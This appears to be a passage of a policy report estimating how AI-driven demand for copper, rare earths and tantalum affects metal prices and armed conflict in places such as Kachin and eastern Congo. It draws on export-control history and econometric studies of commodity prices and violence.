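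Copper stocks in the warehouses of Comex, the American metals exchange, rose from 320,000 to nearly 770,000 short tons, according to SMM's *The U.S. Copper Tariff Trade Is Fading* (2026). The increase, about 400,000 tonnes, is two to four times Kpler's figure for AI's copper use in all of 2026, and by the price rule it would add about 6 percent to the world price. Meanwhile, Chinese stocks fell to 78,300 tonnes. Copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September 2026, and analysts pointed to tariffs and supply, according to Yicai Global's *Copper Prices Soar to New Record Amid Supply, US Tariff Concerns*.

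Stockpiles push prices down when their owners sell. *US copper build-up intensifies on tariff risk* (Hotter, 2026) reported that as early as June, traders were wondering whether their copper stockpile was a hedge or a trap. By late November, exporters were asking logistics companies about shipping some of the copper back out of the United States, and the price had fallen to $11,826 (MiningMX, *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand*, 2026).

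The November slump also had a good deal to do with AI. According to 金融界's *美元走弱、AI交易回暖，铜价12月初反弹* (2026), copper lost nearly 15 percent in its worst month since 2011 as investors began to doubt how long spending on data centres would last, and its price had tracked technology shares increasingly closely all year. Jamasmie (2026) reports in *Funds cut copper exposure as prices retreat* that investment funds cut the value of their net bets on higher prices by more than two-thirds in eight weeks. When AI shares recovered in early December, so did copper, to as much as $12,567.

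Data centres kept using copper in November, and the metal was so scarce in China that buyers paid a record premium for immediate delivery. Wang Wei, an analyst at Galaxy Futures, told 中新经纬 (*铜价大跌，原因找到了*, 2026) that hopes for AI and expectations of American tariffs had faded together, and that the fall in price had wiped out almost all the gains from the AI theme. He also blamed the prospect of higher US interest rates and a stronger dollar. Because so many causes acted in the same weeks, it is impossible to tell how many of the 15 points were due to AI.

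Speculation of this kind counts towards AI's share, since nobody would have bought copper on hopes for data centres if there were none. It can also affect the price more than the metal AI uses. If doubts about AI caused even a third of November's fall, they lowered the price by about 5 percent in a month, more than the 1 to 3 percent calculated above for AI's purchases. But optimism about AI can disappear within weeks, unlike those purchases.

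### Why AI gets more of the credit than it has earned

News reports often give the immediate cause of a price move and then list long-term reasons for buying the metal. The Brussels Times' *Copper prices reach record high* (2026) attributes the September record to speculation about tariffs, then names the energy transition, AI and defence as sources of growing demand. A reader could easily conclude that AI caused the record. The headline of The Northern Miner's *AI to boost copper demand 50% by 2040* goes further, although data centres account for only about a tenth of the growth in world demand in the S&P Global study it describes. The article says that mine outages and American stockpiling had pushed prices above the level that current consumption would suggest.

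Economists have better ways to separate the causes of price rises, but none yet isolates AI. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (Bastianin, Rossini and Zoso, 2026, preliminary draft) uses monthly data from 2006 to 2023 on ore production, world industrial output, metal prices and Google searches such as "buy an electric car" and "buy a laptop". It sorts unexpected price rises by what else happened in the same month. A rise counts as a supply shock if ore production and industrial output both fell, and as a general boom if both increased. It counts as demand from the energy and digital transition if searches for batteries, solar panels, electric cars and gadgets increased.

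A typical surge in transition demand raised the price of copper by 2.2 percent at first and 3.2 percent after three months, and the effect faded slowly. Ore production barely changed, which fits a low elasticity of supply. Transition demand explained 57 percent of copper's price movements between December 2021 and June 2022, compared with 8 percent in early 2009. These results support the idea that a few fast-growing products can move the price of a widely used metal. But the 57 percent is probably too high, because the researchers chose the ten search terms for each metal by how well they tracked that metal's price. None of the terms cover data centres, and the data end in 2023, before most of the AI building boom.

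## The 2010 rare earths dispute and the export controls that followed

The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, according to Sanderson's *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute. China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths at the time and was limiting exports. The price later fell. AI had no part in this, but the episode shows how a small metal market behaves when the main producer restricts supply, and how long the high price lasts.

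Rare earths are 17 metals that occur in the same ores. Light ones such as cerium and neodymium are fairly plentiful, but heavy ones such as dysprosium and terbium are much scarcer. Magnet makers add small amounts of the heavy ones so that magnets keep their strength when hot, as in an electric car's motor.

### Quotas, a collision and a halt in shipments

From 1985, China encouraged rare earth exports by refunding exporters' value-added tax. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, describe how the government later began restricting exports. It introduced export quotas in 1999, ended the refunds in 2005, added export duties in 2007 and lowered the quota every year from 2005 to 2010. It wanted to keep the metals for Chinese factories and to limit pollution from mining.

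China made its sharpest cut to the rare earth export quota in July 2010. Klimek, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*, put the cut at 40 percent, from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000. But exporters had used only 53 percent of the 2009 quota, or about 26,500 tonnes, according to trading-company figures cited by Andrew Erickson (2019). The new limit was therefore still slightly above what China had legally exported the year before, though it left little room for growth, and 2009 had been a recession year.

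On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later Japanese companies began to report that Chinese rare earth shipments had stopped. Japan agreed on 24 September to release the captain. Chinese customs offices cleared some shipments a few days later, but traders reported delays until mid-November.

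### Was there an embargo?

China denied reports of an embargo, and some researchers doubt that there was one. Writing for Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy, Evenett and Fritz (2023) checked the reports against customs data. The value of Japan's rare earth imports from China fell sharply in October and November 2010. It fell just as sharply at least three more times by 2013, and they found no allegations of an embargo on those occasions.

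Import values are a poor guide to quantities when prices are moving fast, so Evenett and Fritz also compared buyers with one another. For each month from 2010 to 2019, they calculated each buyer's share of China's rare earth sales to the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia, then divided it by that buyer's median share. If China had singled out Japan, Japan's share should have dropped well below its median. Large drops were rare for Japan. Australia had far more, with a share at least 75 percent below its median in 24 of the 120 months.

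This method is much less sensitive to a cut in Japan's supplies than to a cut in Australia's, because Japan normally takes about half of these sales and Australia takes less than 1 percent. If shipments to Japan halve and everyone else's stay the same, Japan's share falls by a third, from 50 to 33 percent. For its share to fall by 75 percent, shipments to Japan would have to fall by about 86 percent. For Australia, a cut of about 75 percent in shipments is enough. The two analysts also looked for drops lasting three months, but the reported halt lasted two.

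Wang and colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, add that the customs categories lump cheap cerium together with valuable heavy rare earths, and that monthly totals can hide a stoppage that began in the last ten days of September. They give more weight to traders' reports from the time. In a Japanese government survey that month, all 31 firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles to exports. China's *People's Daily* wrote in 2012 that China had in fact halted shipments.

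Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* lists a ban on exports to Japan from 21 September to 20 November 2010. Ifri, a French research institute, suggested in 2010 that shipments might have fallen anyway because exporters had nearly used up the year's quota. But industry observers did not expect the quota to run out until late October at the earliest, according to Wang and colleagues, and Chinese producers with quota to spare were also holding back shipments.

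It therefore seems more likely than not that China halted rare earth shipments to Japan for about two months without announcing it, though some shipments still got through. The halt matters less for prices than the debate over it suggests, because prices peaked in the summer of 2011, more than half a year after shipments resumed.

### What ended the price spike

The price of cerium, one of the cheapest rare earths, also rose, from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, published by Human Progress, a newsletter that argues for free markets. Under the price rule in the previous section, with elasticities that sum to 0.25, a 26-fold rise like dysprosium's would require the loss of more than half the supply. The quota removed far less. Much of the rise probably came from panic buying by manufacturers who did not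 know how long supplies would last.

Buyers then found that they could manage with less. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) treats the episode as a best case for a country trying to hurt another by withholding a material, yet concludes that adjustments by buyers and sellers kept the harm to Japan small. Recycling and substitution cut demand within months, while magnet designers needed more time to reduce the dysprosium in each magnet. Smuggling, rerouted cargoes and company stocks kept some metal flowing.

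Companies replaced rare earths fastest where they were convenient but not essential. Ifri-CIGS (2012) reported that some makers of high-end glass replaced the cerium oxide in their polishing powder with materials such as zirconium. World demand for rare earths fell by 11.8 percent between 2010 and 2013, while supply rose and prices fell, according to a US Defense Department report summarised by the American Geosciences Institute.

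Companies also invented ways to use less. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify patents for better use of rare earths and match each one to an industry. After 2010, such patenting surged outside China, by more than patenting in general. After the restrictions, annual export growth outside China rose by 0.35 percentage points, relative to the average industry, in industries one standard deviation more dependent on rare earths. In the paper's economic model, China gains a great deal from restricting exports if technology stays fixed, but other countries' GDP losses almost disappear if companies can innovate.

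New mines mostly opened too late to explain the fall in prices. Japan put $250 million into the Australian company Lynas in 2011, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. But mines outside China produced only about 24,000 tonnes in 2015, compared with 122,000 tonnes in 2021, according to the US Geological Survey data that Evenett and Fritz use. The Mountain Pass mine in California resumed work only in 2017, and Klimek and colleagues say it supplied about 15 percent of the world's rare earth oxide by 2020. The prospect of new mines may still have calmed buyers earlier, since companies and governments had begun looking for other suppliers before the boat collision.

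The legal challenge took even longer. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. A panel ruled against China's quotas and duties, the WTO's appeal judges upheld the ruling in August 2014, and China relaxed the restrictions in 2015. By then prices were far below their peak. Alfaro and colleagues write that prices stayed high for about five years, which could also be true if they mean high compared with 2009.

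Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell, then partly returned. China supplied 78 percent of Japan's rare earth imports by value in 2000–2010, 39 percent in 2015–2019 and 46 percent in 2020–2021. Sanderson cites Bloomberg figures showing a share of about 76 percent in January 2026, though a single month is a weak basis for comparison. Chinese ore and magnets were cheap, and many buyers went back to them once they could.

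For fragile states, the episode is useful only as evidence of how prices and buyers behave. China is a strong state with a large budget and its own factories to supply, and it restricted exports on purpose. High prices did not finance rebels there or put its finances at risk. A weak government or armed group selling the same metals can still expect prices to follow a similar path, with a windfall that may last a year or two before buyers learn to use less.

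### Export controls from 2023 to 2026

China now relies mostly on licences, which let officials decide who may buy. The table gives the main steps.

| Start | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium: exporters need a licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony: general ban on sales to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
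| April 2025 | Seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium: exporters need a licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) for Japan's military | In force in June 2026 |

The April 2025 licences caused the most disruption. The price of dysprosium in Europe tripled within a month to $850 a kilogram, about a third of its 2011 peak, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo. By 2026, dysprosium and terbium were selling in Europe for around five times their price in China, the IEA found. Several car and machinery makers cut production or stopped assembly lines for a time because magnets did not arrive.

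The shortage of magnets soon eased. China's magnet exports to the United States fell steeply from April to June 2025 but returned to their 2024 average in July. For the full year, Chinese exports of rare earths and rare earth products reached a record 62,585 tonnes, 12.9 percent more than in 2024. But exports of the controlled metals declined, and shipments of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Sanderson concludes that China wants to keep selling finished magnets while keeping control of the materials that foreign magnet makers need.

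In October 2025 China went much further. Its new rules would have required a company outside China to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of their value. China suspended the rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, in cars, electronics, defence and energy. That figure is a measure of exposure, and it appears to count the whole value of goods that depend on rare earths, as though their makers had no stocks or substitutes and China issued no licences. The losses in 2025, when China did issue licences, were a tiny fraction of that amount.

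The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November China's Ministry of Commerce extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Two weeks later the ministry also extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). China never suspended the April 2025 licensing requirements (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Buyers therefore still face the rules that hurt them in 2025, and every two months or so they may learn that the harsher ones have returned.

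### Stockpiles as a buffer

The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost all countries other than the dominant supplier a combined net total of under $900 million a year, far less than the cost of idling car factories for even a few weeks. Stockpiles are well suited to disruptions like the one in 2025, when British companies' main problem was late deliveries. Three months' worth of magnets would have covered most of the gap in American imports. When China restricted exports to Japan in early 2026, the Japanese government stressed that its stockpiles could cushion a short disruption, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

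A stockpile only helps if it holds materials in a form the country can use. Dysprosium oxide, for example, is little use to a country that cannot turn it into metal and then magnets. Buying for a stockpile also adds to demand, as American copper hoarding did, so a government that starts during a shortage makes it worse.

Large stockpiles in rich countries make price spikes smaller, so armed groups that tax mines gain less from the spikes. Filling the stockpiles in calm years raises prices a little, and some of the extra revenue reaches the same groups.

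### Heavy rare earths from Kachin

Much of China's heavy rare earth supply now comes from Myanmar. These metals occur in shallow clays, mostly in southern China and across the border in Kachin, Myanmar's northernmost state. Small crews can mine the clay with simple methods. They often wash out the metals with ammonium sulphate in pits near the mine, which does considerable environmental damage. Production grew in Kachin as China's own clay deposits ran down and the Chinese government closed most of the country's mines because of pollution and illegal digging. Myanmar's clays are now the world's largest source of heavy rare earths, and in the first ten months of 2025 the country supplied 52 percent of China's imports of rare earth raw materials.

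The Kachin Border Guard Force, a militia allied with Myanmar's military government, controlled the main mining area until late October 2024, when the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) captured it. The KIA then imposed a 20 percent levy on exported concentrate, the partly processed material that the mines sell. Shipments to China fell to just over 300 tonnes in March 2025, 89 percent less than a year earlier. China closed border gates, then negotiated with the KIA, and trade recovered quickly from April. China agreed in October 2025 to reopen the gates to normal trade. By mid-2026 the KIA's political wing controlled most of Myanmar's rare earth mines.

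These figures allow only rough estimates of shipments and revenue. The March 2025 drop implies that Myanmar shipped about 2,800 tonnes in March 2024, or 33,000 tonnes a year at that pace. China imported 101,062 tonnes of rare earths of all kinds in 2025, and 52 percent of that would be about 53,000 tonnes. If the true figure is between 30,000 and 50,000 tonnes and the concentrate sells for around $25 a kilogram, the levy would bring in $150 million to $250 million a year. The price is a guess, because the concentrate contains both cheap and expensive metals. In 2025, lanthanum oxide sold for about $1 a kilogram and neodymium oxide for $73.

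If the KIA charges its 20 percent on value, its income rises in step with the price. M23 charges a flat fee per kilogram at Rubaya, so a rare earth boom would benefit the KIA more directly than a tantalum boom benefits M23. The KIA has fought the central government on and off since the 1960s, so rare earths did not start this war. It took the mines while opponents of the military government were gaining ground in much of the country, including places with nothing to mine, so the capture alone is weak evidence that rare earths drew the KIA there.

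The KIA also has only one customer, China, which takes all of Myanmar's rare earths. The KIA therefore sells at a price based on the Chinese market, well below what European buyers pay. Chinese export controls keep dysprosium inside China and, if anything, lower its price there. Foreign demand still reaches Kachin through China's large magnet exports, but Chinese magnet makers are trying to use less of the heavy metals.

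The disruption in Kachin may also have affected the rest of the world. China introduced its April 2025 export licences a month after shipments from Myanmar collapsed, and Sanderson suggests that Beijing may have wanted to keep scarce heavy rare earths at home. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation interprets the controls as retaliation for American tariffs, and both motives may have played a part. If Sanderson is right, a local war over who taxes a few mines helped shut car assembly lines in Europe. The shock would then have spread from a fragile state to rich countries, whereas this report is mainly concerned with effects in the other direction.

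### How much of the demand is AI's

Most rare earth magnets go into motors. Antaike, a Chinese metals consultancy that Sanderson cites, found that electric and hybrid vehicles, household appliances and industrial robots accounted for over 70 percent of the neodymium magnets used in China in 2025. Wind turbines and weapons take some of the rest. The IEA estimate given earlier puts data centres' demand in 2030 at only 3 percent of the 2024 total for all rare earths. Data centres' share of heavy rare earths is probably lower, because disk drives and fans run cooler than car motors, so their magnets need less dysprosium.

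Suppose data centres nevertheless added 3 percent to demand for the rare earths Kachin sells. The price would rise by 3 percent if the elasticities of supply and demand sum to 1, and by about 13 percent if they sum to 0.25. On the estimate above, the KIA's levy would bring in an extra $5 million to $30 million a year. AI accounts for only part of data centres' demand, so it would add less than this.

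Robots could increase AI's share of magnet demand. They already account for a good part of that demand, and if better AI leads companies to buy many more of them, the extra magnets should count as AI demand. Antaike's figure combines robots with cars and appliances, so it does not show how large this effect might be.

So far, decisions in Beijing have mattered far more to the KIA's income. China sets production quotas for its own mines and refineries, and since August 2025 those quotas have also covered imported ore. A large increase in quotas in 2023 and 2024 helped push down global rare earth prices.

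## What studies find about mineral prices and violence

A higher price for dysprosium gives the KIA more money, but fighting in Kachin may not increase, because the opportunity-cost effect could outweigh the predation effect. Researchers have produced more than 350 statistical studies of commodity prices and armed conflict since 2002, and some of the best known contradict each other.

### How to test for an effect

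Early studies found more civil war in countries that export minerals than in countries that don't. But mineral exporters also differ in their geography, politics and history, any of which could explain the wars. War can also make a country depend on minerals, because it drives away manufacturing and tourism more easily than mining, which has to stay where the ore is.

Later studies use changes in world prices, which people in any one mining district can hardly influence. Suppose the copper price doubles, and the yearly chance of violence rises from 17 to 23 percent in districts with a copper mine and from 5 to 6 percent in other districts of the same country. The chance would probably have risen by one percentage point in the mining districts even without the price change, so researchers would attribute the remaining five points to the price. Economists call this a difference-in-differences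 design.

The method assumes that both groups of districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that local violence does not move the world price. The second assumption is safe for a gold mine in Mali but doubtful for coltan, because fighting in DR Congo can cut off a large part of world supply and so raise the price.

### Mines in Africa, 1997 to 2010

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine!*, divided Africa into roughly 10,000 squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres on each side at the equator. They recorded whether any political violence occurred in each square each year, using ACLED, a database that draws on press and aid-agency reports and counts riots and protests as well as battles. They combined these records with a commercial database of mines and the world price of the mineral each square mainly produced. They had prices for 14 minerals.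 The main results leave out diamonds, whose quality varies too much for a single price, and tantalum, which has no proper world price series, but adding both changed the results little.

Their central equation is

violence = α × (mine × log of world price) + square effect + country-year effect + error

The square effect controls for everything permanent about a place, such as its distance from the capital, and the country-year effect controls for everything that affects a whole country in a given year, such as an election or a coup. α then measures the extra violence in mining squares when their mineral becomes more expensive.

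In squares where a mine operated throughout the period, a doubling of the mineral's price raised the chance of at least one violent event in a year by about 5 percentage points (α = 0.072). A one-standard-deviation rise in price, which is slightly more than a doubling, raised the chance from 16.9 to 22.5 percent. The effect in nearby squares was about a third as large. As a check, the economists gave each mining square the price of a randomly chosen mineral and repeated this 1,000 times, and the effect disappeared.

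The violence often fell short of war. A doubling of the price raised the chance of riots or protests by about 3 percentage points, of attacks on civilians by 2.8 and of battles by 1.1. The effect on battles disappeared when the analysis also included squares where mines had operated for only part of the period.

The effect was almost twice as large for expensive minerals as for cheap ones. It was strong where foreign companies owned the mines, and too weak to detect where domestic companies did. Berman and colleagues suggest that national armies may protect domestic companies better, or that foreign companies may be more willing to pay extortion money. They cite Kun Hou Mining, a Chinese gold company that Global Witness accused of giving money, rations and AK-47 rifles to militias in eastern Congo. The effect was weaker for foreign companies that followed social responsibility standards.

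Mineral prices nearly tripled in real terms over the period, mostly because of demand from China, India and other emerging economies. This makes the price boom the closest precedent for one driven by AI. The study's best-known result is that the boom might explain up to a quarter of average violence across African countries, though that figure depends heavily on the averaging method.

| Violence that the price rise explains | Estimate from event counts | Estimate from linear model |
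|---|---|---|
| Average over all countries with mines | 24% | 14% |
| Average over countries with more than 50 events | 16% | 8% |
| All recorded violence in Africa | 7.7% | 3.5% |

The top row gives Mauritania, which had only a few violent events, as much weight as DR Congo, which had many. The bottom row is the better guide to the number of people at risk. Berman and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because the mine data cover mostly large industrial sites. The lack of data on hand-dug mines matters most in eastern Congo, where people dig by hand.

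### What happens after a rebel group wins a mine

ACLED also records who won each battle, so Berman and colleagues could follow rebel groups after they captured territory. When a group won a battle in a mining area, its chance of starting to fight in any other given square the following year rose by 4 percentage points. Victories elsewhere made no difference. Since an average group could operate in 335 squares, the economists calculate about 13 additional violent events, compared with an average of fewer than four per group per year. They call this a tripling, though 13 events on top of four would more than quadruple the total. They also say the calculation is very rough.

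A group might capture a mine because it is already getting stronger, and a stronger group would fight more anyway. To test this, the economists looked at battles in mining areas that left the territory in the same hands. Later fighting increased only a fifth as much after these battles as after rebel victories, which suggests that holding the mine matters. But a group that wins is probably stronger than one that fights to a draw, so the test does not settle the question. The result also rests on only 54 cases of rebels winning mining territory.

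A separate test avoids that problem by using mineral prices. When the minerals in a rebel group's ethnic homeland became more expensive, the group fought more outside the homeland too. Together, the two tests are fairly good evidence that mineral money helps existing rebellions spread, but they provide little evidence that it starts new ones.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Higher prices do not always bring more violence. Dube and Vargas (*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, 2009) studied Colombia's civil war using records of over 21,000 events between 1988 and 2005. They compared how violence changed with world prices in municipalities that grew more or less coffee, and in municipalities with and without oil.

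The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. According to Berman and colleagues, the version of the study published in 2013 estimated that the fall led to 14 to 31 percent more violence in the average coffee municipality, depending on the measure. The 2009 draft had put the increase at 4 to 8 percent. Wages fell in the same places, and fighters became cheaper to hire because both the guerrillas and the paramilitaries recruited poor rural workers, an example of the opportunity-cost effect.

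Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and according to the draft, this led to 13 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 percent more in places with pipelines. Oil employs few people, so the boom did little for wages, but it increased the royalties that town halls received. Armed groups stole from both town halls and pipelines. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of over half the town budget.

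Dube and Vargas also tested whether farmers had replaced coffee with coca, the raw material of cocaine, and the drug trade had then caused the violence. Satellite images showed no additional coca planting in the coffee regions. The prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco affected violence as coffee prices did, while coal and gold prices affected it as oil prices did. The difference therefore seems to depend on how many people work to produce each product.

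### Why studies of whole countries find less

Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, studied entire countries and found that changes in export prices had no effect on new conflicts, even when the changes were large and the countries at high risk. Rising prices made existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. This contradicts the theory that rebels are more tempted to seize a richer state, and fits better with governments spending the extra revenue on their armies or individuals having less reason to fight. In a 2011 draft, Bazzi and Blattman called the evidence for every such mechanism weak at best and suspected that publication bias had distorted the field.

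Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Bazzi and Blattman had combined each country's export prices into an index and updated the weights as exports changed. If a country exports coffee and copper in equal amounts and unrest closes the copper mine, copper's weight falls and the index changes for reasons unrelated to world prices. When Ciccone kept the weights fixed, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices lowered the risk of a new civil war by about 30 percent, while the updated weights showed no clear effect.

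Fixed weights are the better choice because political trouble often disrupts exports before a war begins. But many of Ciccone's results are barely statistically significant, and the gain comes from farm prices alone. For minerals, oil and gas, which Ciccone combined, most of the estimated effects on the start of civil wars were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In sub-Saharan Africa, the estimates for three-year price changes pointed towards fewer new wars.

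Violence near African mines can rise with mineral prices while whole countries become no more likely to start a war. Local and national studies measure different things. Suppose a copper boom pays for a better army, which lowers the chance of violence by one percentage point in every district, while more theft raises it by one point in mining districts. The chance of violence stays the same in mining districts and falls in the rest of the country. A local study would still find that the boom raised violence by one point, because it compares mining districts with the others and its country-year effect removes any change shared by the whole country. A national study would find that violence fell.

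National studies also average out local differences. A price rise might increase fighting around a few mines and reduce it on a million farms while hardly changing the national total.

### The evidence from 46 natural experiments

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 3,300 papers for studies that used world price changes in this way. They found 46 and could express 88 estimates from 37 of them as the change in conflict, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in price. The average effect across all commodities was zero, but the effects differed by commodity.

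The table shows two averages. One gives most weight to the most precise estimates. The other allows the true effect to differ between studies, so it spreads the weight more evenly. A star marks results that are statistically hard to tell from zero.

| Commodity | What theory predicts when the price rises | Precision-weighted average | Average allowing for differences | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
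| Farm goods | Less conflict, because wages rise | −0.021 | −0.009* | 45 |
| Oil and gas | More conflict, because loot grows and wages don't | +0.010 | +0.010 | 13 |
| Hand-dug minerals | Unclear, because wages and loot both grow | +0.004 | +0.004 | 16 |
| Minerals from large mines | More conflict, because loot grows and wages don't | 0.000* | +0.003* | 4 |
| Several types together | Unclear | +0.004* | +0.006* | 10 |

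The numbers look tiny because conflict varies a lot for reasons unrelated to prices. On the same scale, the farm-goods figure of −0.021 implies that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee regions of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent. Higher prices for hand-dug minerals have the opposite effect, about a fifth as strong.

The oil result is the firmest, since both averages agree. The farm result is less secure and has exceptions. Higher banana prices increased conflict in the Philippines only where large plantations, not small farmers, grew the fruit. Hand-dug minerals are the hardest case for theory because the predation and opportunity-cost effects are both at work. On average, the predation effect seems slightly stronger.

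Blair and colleagues also found that results did not differ significantly between studies of the start, presence or intensity of conflict, or between studies of countries and studies of smaller areas. This suggests that the type of commodity explains most of the disagreement. But they had only 20 estimates for minerals, so they could easily have missed a real difference between local and national effects.

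### Gaps in the data

The price shocks in these studies mostly ended by 2010. The researchers also assume that mines receive the world price, an assumption that was more accurate before export controls split some metal markets in two.

ACLED counts each day of a long clash as a separate event, so one six-day attack in Burundi in 2002 became six events. Berman and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether any violence occurred, but that measure cannot register a worsening war in a district that already sees fighting every year.

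Violence might also appear to rise during a mining boom only because news coverage improves as companies and journalists arrive. However, the economists found similar results with a second database that includes only deadly events, which reporters are less likely to miss.

Few of the results apply specifically to fragile states. Blair and colleagues planned to estimate a separate effect for each country, but most countries had too few studies. Berman and colleagues found that most measures of government quality made little difference to the effect of mineral prices on violence. Corruption and religious division appeared to strengthen the effect, but Zambia and Botswana were among the most religiously divided countries in their sample, and both are fairly peaceful.

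The studies also do not fully cover the minerals that matter for electronics. Berman and colleagues included copper and tin but had no prices for cobalt, lithium or tungsten. Most of the evidence on hand-dug minerals concerns gold and diamonds, which are far easier to smuggle than coltan. Even at its 2010 price, a pound of gold was worth more than 100 times as much as a pound of coltan in early 2026.

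### Copper from large mines

The studies give little reason to expect a copper boom to start a war. The four estimates for large mines average close to zero, and Blair and colleagues suggest that rebels have little to gain from a site they would need engineers to run. But a boom could still bring smaller kinds of violence. Berman and colleagues found more trouble around large mines, mostly riots, protests and attacks on civilians, which many studies of armed conflict would not count.

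Data centres' demand could raise the copper price by about 5 percent by 2030, as calculated earlier. By their estimate (α = 0.072), that would raise the chance of violence in a copper-mining square by about 0.35 percentage points, from 16.9 to roughly 17.3 percent. The study covered 237 mining squares in Africa with a known main mineral, and 10 to 15 percent of them, or about 24 to 36, produced mainly copper. Across all the copper squares, a 5 percent price rise would cause violence in one additional square about once every 8 to 12 years. A 10 percent rise would do so every 4 to 6 years. More copper mines have opened since 2010, which would make the effect somewhat larger, but AI accounts for only part of data centres' demand, which would make its share of the effect smaller. The calculation also leaves out the effect on government budgets.

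### Hand-dug coltan

Coltan is among the hand-dug minerals, for which higher prices slightly increase conflict, and its price has moved much more than copper's. If the 158 percent rise in tantalum prices in early 2026 had reached every coltan mine, the chance of violence in a coltan area would have risen by about 7 percentage points, using the same α. AI could be responsible for anywhere from none to 66 of the 158 points of the price rise, so it would account for at most 2 of those 7 points. The estimate comes from industrial mines, so applying it to hand-dug pits is questionable, and M23's flat tax per kilogram would weaken the effect in the areas it controls.

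The effect of a price rise on violence also depends on its cause. These studies measure what happens when the price rises and the local mine keeps working as before. The coltan price rose largely because the mines at Rubaya collapsed, so diggers there lost their wages and M23 lost its tax revenue. Coltan areas that were still producing got the windfall, and the studies' prediction of more violence applies to them. If AI's demand drove the price up instead, every mine could keep working and sell at the higher price.

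## Tantalum and the war in eastern Congo

How much M23 gains when the price of coltan rises depends on where the group takes its cut and how it sets the amount. Traders, UN investigators and campaigners have described the route from the mines to the smelters in enough detail for a rough estimate of that gain.

### From the pits at Rubaya to a server

Miners at Rubaya dig the ore by hand. According to SMM's *Supply Contraction Drives Up Tantalum Ore Prices*, M23 has not brought in modern machinery because it fears air strikes by the Congolese government. Global Witness has evidence that children work at the sites, and a pit worker told the group that M23 beats and fines people who defy its orders. Amnesty International also accuses M23 fighters of abusing miners, and argues in a statement carried by allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), that the plunder of Congolese gold and coltan by M23 and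 Rwanda may amount to the war crime of pillage.

Traders buy the ore and take it towards Goma by motorbike and car. They pay $4 a kilogram to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government, and show M23's receipt at roadblocks and at the border. Erasto Bahati, whom M23 named governor of North Kivu province in March 2025, chooses the traders and manages the taxes.

UN experts estimated that M23 has earned $800,000 a month from taxing coltan at Rubaya since May 2024, and that smugglers moved over 120 tonnes a month into Rwanda. A tax of $4 a kilogram on 120 tonnes would raise only $480,000 a month, so M23 must collect other taxes, have charged more in 2024, or tax more ore than the experts counted.

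If the ore is 30 percent tantalum oxide, a common grade, the UN figure of 1,440 tonnes of ore a year amounts to about 350 tonnes of tantalum, or 14 percent of world output. The usual estimate for Rubaya's share is 15 percent, so nearly all of its ore seems to leave through Rwanda. ITSCI, the industry scheme that tags bags of ore from approved mines, disputes the UN figure because the amount of tantalum ore it tagged rose by only 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy in 2023.

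Smugglers used to cross the border at lightly watched places, often at night. Since M23 captured Goma in January 2025, many loads have gone through the city's main border post in full view of Rwandan officials. Rwanda's recorded coltan exports were more than 2.5 times higher in 2025 than in 2021. UN experts found that Rwandan authorities had inflated domestic mining figures to disguise the smuggled ore, according to Engineering News' *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, calls coltan Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the conflict.

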